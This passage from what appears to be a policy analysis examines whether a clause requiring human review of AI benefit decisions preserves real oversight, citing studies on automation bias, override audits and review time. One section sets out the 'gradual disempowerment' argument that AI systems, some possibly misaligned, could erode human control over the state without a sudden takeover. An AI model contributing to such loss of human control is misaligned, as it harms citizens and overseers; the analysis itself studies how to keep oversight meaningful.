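| When the act begins | 1.2 million | 75 | All | 6 |
| After staff cuts | 1.2 million | 15 | All | 1.2 |
| After staff cuts, with selective review | 1.2 million | 15 | 240,000 | 6 |
| After growth in the caseload | 6 million | 75 | All | 1.2 |

After the cuts, an official still approves every decision, and the clause's wording is unchanged. A claimant could argue that 1.2 minutes gives the official less control than six, but the clause does not specify a length of time.

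The agency could instead keep the six-minute review and send only a fifth of the cases to a person. Whoever sets the rule for sorting cases would then decide which claimants get a human reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, makes the related point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not only on appointing competent reviewers.

The route in the last row of the table works without any cut. If AI makes applications easy to file and the number of reviewers stays the same, each application gets less review through what Hacker calls drift.

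The agency would probably argue that good software makes long reviews unnecessary, and there is some evidence for this. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an AI assistant that helps courts check debt cases in which the person sued has not responded. Law students who used it worked 25.9 per cent faster than students who did not, and were more accurate. A saving of that size would cut a six-minute review to about 4.4 minutes. The agency would then need 56 reviewers, which would justify cutting 19 posts rather than 60.

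The same study shows why today's level of human control can be a poor baseline: a clause that preserved it could preserve an overloaded process. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each of these cases, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment after manual review. Of these, 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10 per cent should have led to a smaller award, and 32 per cent contained errors that needed correcting before judgment.

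### Whether reviewers correct the software

Review time helps only if reviewers use it to catch mistakes. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some called for "meaningful" oversight. Green found that most research supported none of these approaches. London police, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled risk scores, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people the tool had recommended for release.

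Green concluded that oversight rules give a false sense of security and let agencies shift blame to front-line staff. Green's survey predates today's AI systems, and much of its evidence concerns simple risk scores, but later experiments have found similar problems.

The European Commission's *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes* describes an experiment in which 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose among job or loan applicants with advice from an AI system. The researchers had programmed the system to be either fair or discriminatory, and participants followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests that a public agency's reviewers might also put the agency's targets ahead of fairness.

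In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people pick candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When the recommendations favoured one race, participants' choices tended to mirror them.

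Experts with a view of their own seem to resist an AI's influence better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25 per cent of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI system's estimate. The AI led them to switch sides in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those switches were from a right answer to a wrong one and 29 were the reverse. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

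Reviewers can also reject good advice. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 members of the public to judge whether written statements were true, with help from a fictitious lie detector. The chance that a true statement would get a higher truth rating than a lie was 0.90 for the accurate version of the detector alone and 0.76 for the people using it. Participants disagreed most with the detector when it confidently accused someone of lying. Lie detection is an unusually hard test of human review, since untrained people do no better at it than chance.

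*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination outperformed the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was stronger. A reviewer who improves an agency's decisions this year may therefore make them worse after the agency upgrades its AI.

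The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, finds that people's tendency to over-rely on automated output also seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable they are. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31 per cent of errors they had to understand the rules to spot. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference.

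Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those participants rejected fewer of the AI's wrong figures, but also fewer of its correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. Still, an agency that requires written reasons only when an official overrules the software gives its staff a reason to agree with the software.

The Los Angeles assistant had a more helpful design, quoting the lines in the file that supported each recommendation so that users could check them quickly. In the trial, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases with or without the tool. Those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them. But the students had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case, and a reviewer with 1.2 minutes might simply accept the recommendation.

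Real officials sometimes improve decisions too. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial in child protection, found that an algorithm can improve decisions even when workers do not follow it mechanically. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites a finding that some of them outperform algorithmic recommendations. But a legislature cannot tell in advance which officials will do so.

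### Losing influence without a breach

People could lose influence over the state even if the agency keeps all 75 reviewers and they do their work well. This follows from an argument that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes about society as a whole.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting for instance, and because these systems need people to do the work. A government cannot entirely ignore the taxpayers, soldiers and officials it needs, and officials can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state run largely by AI to one that lives on oil revenue, which depends less on its citizens and tends to listen to them less.

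If AI does more of the work, this dependence weakens. Competition pushes companies and governments to hand over more to AI, because those that hold back fall behind. Companies that profit from automation can also use the money to influence law and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, even without a sudden takeover and if each AI system does what its designers intended.

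Elections and oversight boards could survive throughout. Politicians might still pass the laws while relying on AI for advice on what to pass, how to draft it and what existing law means. The sample clause would not prevent this, because it protects a person's control over particular refusals but does not cover the advice behind the rules the official applies, or the government's dependence on its citizens.

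Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He says they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He cites the history of military technology, in which inventions made new weapons possible but people still chose whether to adopt them.

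The eight cases give this objection some support. Unions, drivers, patients' families and journalists all resisted, and some of them won. But they often needed years, and they had to know that something had changed. Jedlička offers his historical examples as illustrations, not forecasts, and does not show that resistance would be strong or early enough.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is sceptical for a different reason. It finds the argument that people would lose their economic power unconvincing as stated. It gives some weight to a version in which AI systems do not seek power but are moderately misaligned, meaning their goals differ somewhat from what people want.

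Neither side has direct evidence, because no state has yet replaced most of its officials with AI. Human officials catch errors, but they can also question or refuse an instruction, so a test that measures only accuracy leaves out part of what the floor protects.

### Which routes are hardest to see and undo

Reclassification is usually the easiest route to see and undo because it normally leaves a document, such as a new definition, an order or an entry in an inventory, which a court or a new government can cancel. Protection can then return at once if the people and procedures are still in place. In Hungary they were not, and only a minority of the judges came back.

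Outsourcing is harder on both counts. The public can usually find out that a contractor has taken over, but not how it reaches its decisions. Parliament could extend human rights duties to care homes with a short section in a statute, but an agency that has closed its offices and let its staff go would find it much harder to take the work back.

Proxy change is the hardest route to see, because the agency does not have to announce that its reviews have gone from six minutes to 1.2 minutes. It is also often the hardest to undo. A new regulation can correct a change in how something is counted, as with welfare spending, but a legislature cannot bring back lost staff and skill just by restoring a rule or even a budget.

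Suppose a new reviewer in the benefits agency needs a year's training and an experienced one can train two people at a time. The 15 who remain could train 30 in the first year, bringing the agency to 45 reviewers. It would take a second year to get back to the original 75, and in the meantime the trainers would have less time to review files.

The reviewers who stay may also get worse at the job. Green cites research going back to 1983 that found that automating part of a task can erode the skills people need for the rest. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and employers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, which could leave the agency with few applicants to train.

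There is little evidence on how fast this happens in government. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) asked survey respondents to imagine a welfare agency that had laid off so many officials that it could barely correct its AI, but none of the eight cases documents a real agency in that position.

### What drafting could fix

Look-through wording, which covers measures according to their effects rather than their labels, would cover a refusal renamed as a suspension, and probably a new benefit that replaces an old one. But an agency that buys a tool to summarise files could not be sure whether a judge would later find that doing so had reduced human control. The wording also helps only after somebody sues. Claimants rarely know how long an official looked at their file, and the patients suing UnitedHealth waited more than two years for an order requiring the company to hand over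 internal records.

To stop public authorities from evading the duty by outsourcing decisions, the clause could attach the duty to the function, binding "any body that makes such a decision for a public authority or with public money". Contractors would charge more to cover the risk of lawsuits, and some small charities might stop taking public work. The reference to money would cover charities that run their own publicly funded schemes, but it could also cover a university that refuses someone a publicly funded scholarship. Without that reference, courts would again have to decide who acts for the state.

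An independent body could decide which systems the clause covers. Under Green's stricter proposal, an agency could use an algorithm only after justifying it in writing, showing evidence that the planned human oversight works, and winning approval in a public review. That would delay useful systems as well as bad ones.

The number of staff an outside review body needs depends on how much it checks. US civilian agencies listed about 3,600 AI uses for 2025. Checking all of them at two days each would take 7,200 working days, or 36 full-time staff for a year. Checking only the 110 uses that agencies first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not would take 220 days, little more than one person's year. But this narrower check would miss any system that an agency did not list or never presumed to be high-impact. A government that appoints the people who classify systems can also choose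 people who will agree with it.

Waivers are sometimes necessary, for example when a flood brings an agency ten times its usual number of claims. A waiver could expire after 90 days unless someone outside the agency renews it. This adds paperwork, and a missed deadline might end a useful arrangement. Renewal can also become routine, or the agency can give the system a new status, as ICE did when it relisted its licence plate reader as a pilot. If the agency lets its reviewers go during the waiver, it will lack the staff to meet its review duty when the waiver ends, so the waiver should require the agency to keep them.

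A minimum review time directly addresses the staffing example. If a reviewer costs $80,000 a year, keeping the 60 posts costs $4.8 million, or $4 per decision. But the time spent on a file does not prove that anybody read it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better once the researchers accounted for other differences. A fixed time also wastes effort on easy cases. A caseload limit would be more flexible and easier to check. The agency's original staffing meant 16,000 decisions per reviewer a year, which an auditor could check against the payroll.

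Override audits examine how often reviewers overrule the software, but the rate alone can mislead. Suppose the software gets 20 of every 1,000 decisions wrong. A perfect reviewer overrules those 20. A careless reviewer who overrules 20 at random has the same override rate, but would on average correct fewer than one error and reverse more than 19 correct decisions, raising the error rate from 2 to 3.9 per cent. An agency that has to meet a target override rate could overrule decisions at random without anyone noticing.

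A better audit checks whether reviewers catch the errors that matter. Auditors can plant files with known mistakes, although these take time to prepare and staff may learn to recognise them.

The agency could also have officials decide every case before they see the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a method in which a human and an AI first judge each case independently did better than the usual method of showing people the AI's advice. This was true even when the advice came with explanations, but not where people were no more accurate than a coin flip. However, officials would no longer save time by starting from the AI's answer. If the official and the AI disagreed in a tenth of the 1.2 million cases, and a second official spent six minutes on each disagreement, the agency would need another 12,000 hours, or seven and a half more reviewers.

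### When more review makes decisions worse

All of these remedies rest on the assumption that human control is worth keeping, but human control sometimes lowers accuracy. Suppose the benefits software is right 96 per cent of the time on its own and 94 per cent after human review. The clause would then cause 24,000 extra errors a year. An agency that cut its reviewers would have a good defence, because claimants as a group would get more correct decisions.

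The legislature could allow an exception where an agency proves by testing that review does harm. Independent auditors would have to choose the test files and repeat the test after every major software update. If the agency ran the test itself, it could pick files that the software handles well, and the exception would become another proxy change.

Another option is to let software approve claims alone and use reviewers only to check refusals. *AllotNet* proposes a similar rule: the system may prepare a queue for a person but may not reject anyone by itself. If reviewers could only overturn refusals, their mistakes would cost public money but would not deprive an eligible person of a benefit. Participants in Loconte and colleagues' study mostly erred this way, believing people whom the detector had flagged as lying. Some legislatures would accept mistaken approvals for benefits but not for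 pilot's licences, where they could kill people.

An accuracy test also needs a known right answer. An auditor can check whether a claimant's income was below the limit, but may have no way to check whether a prisoner deserved parole.
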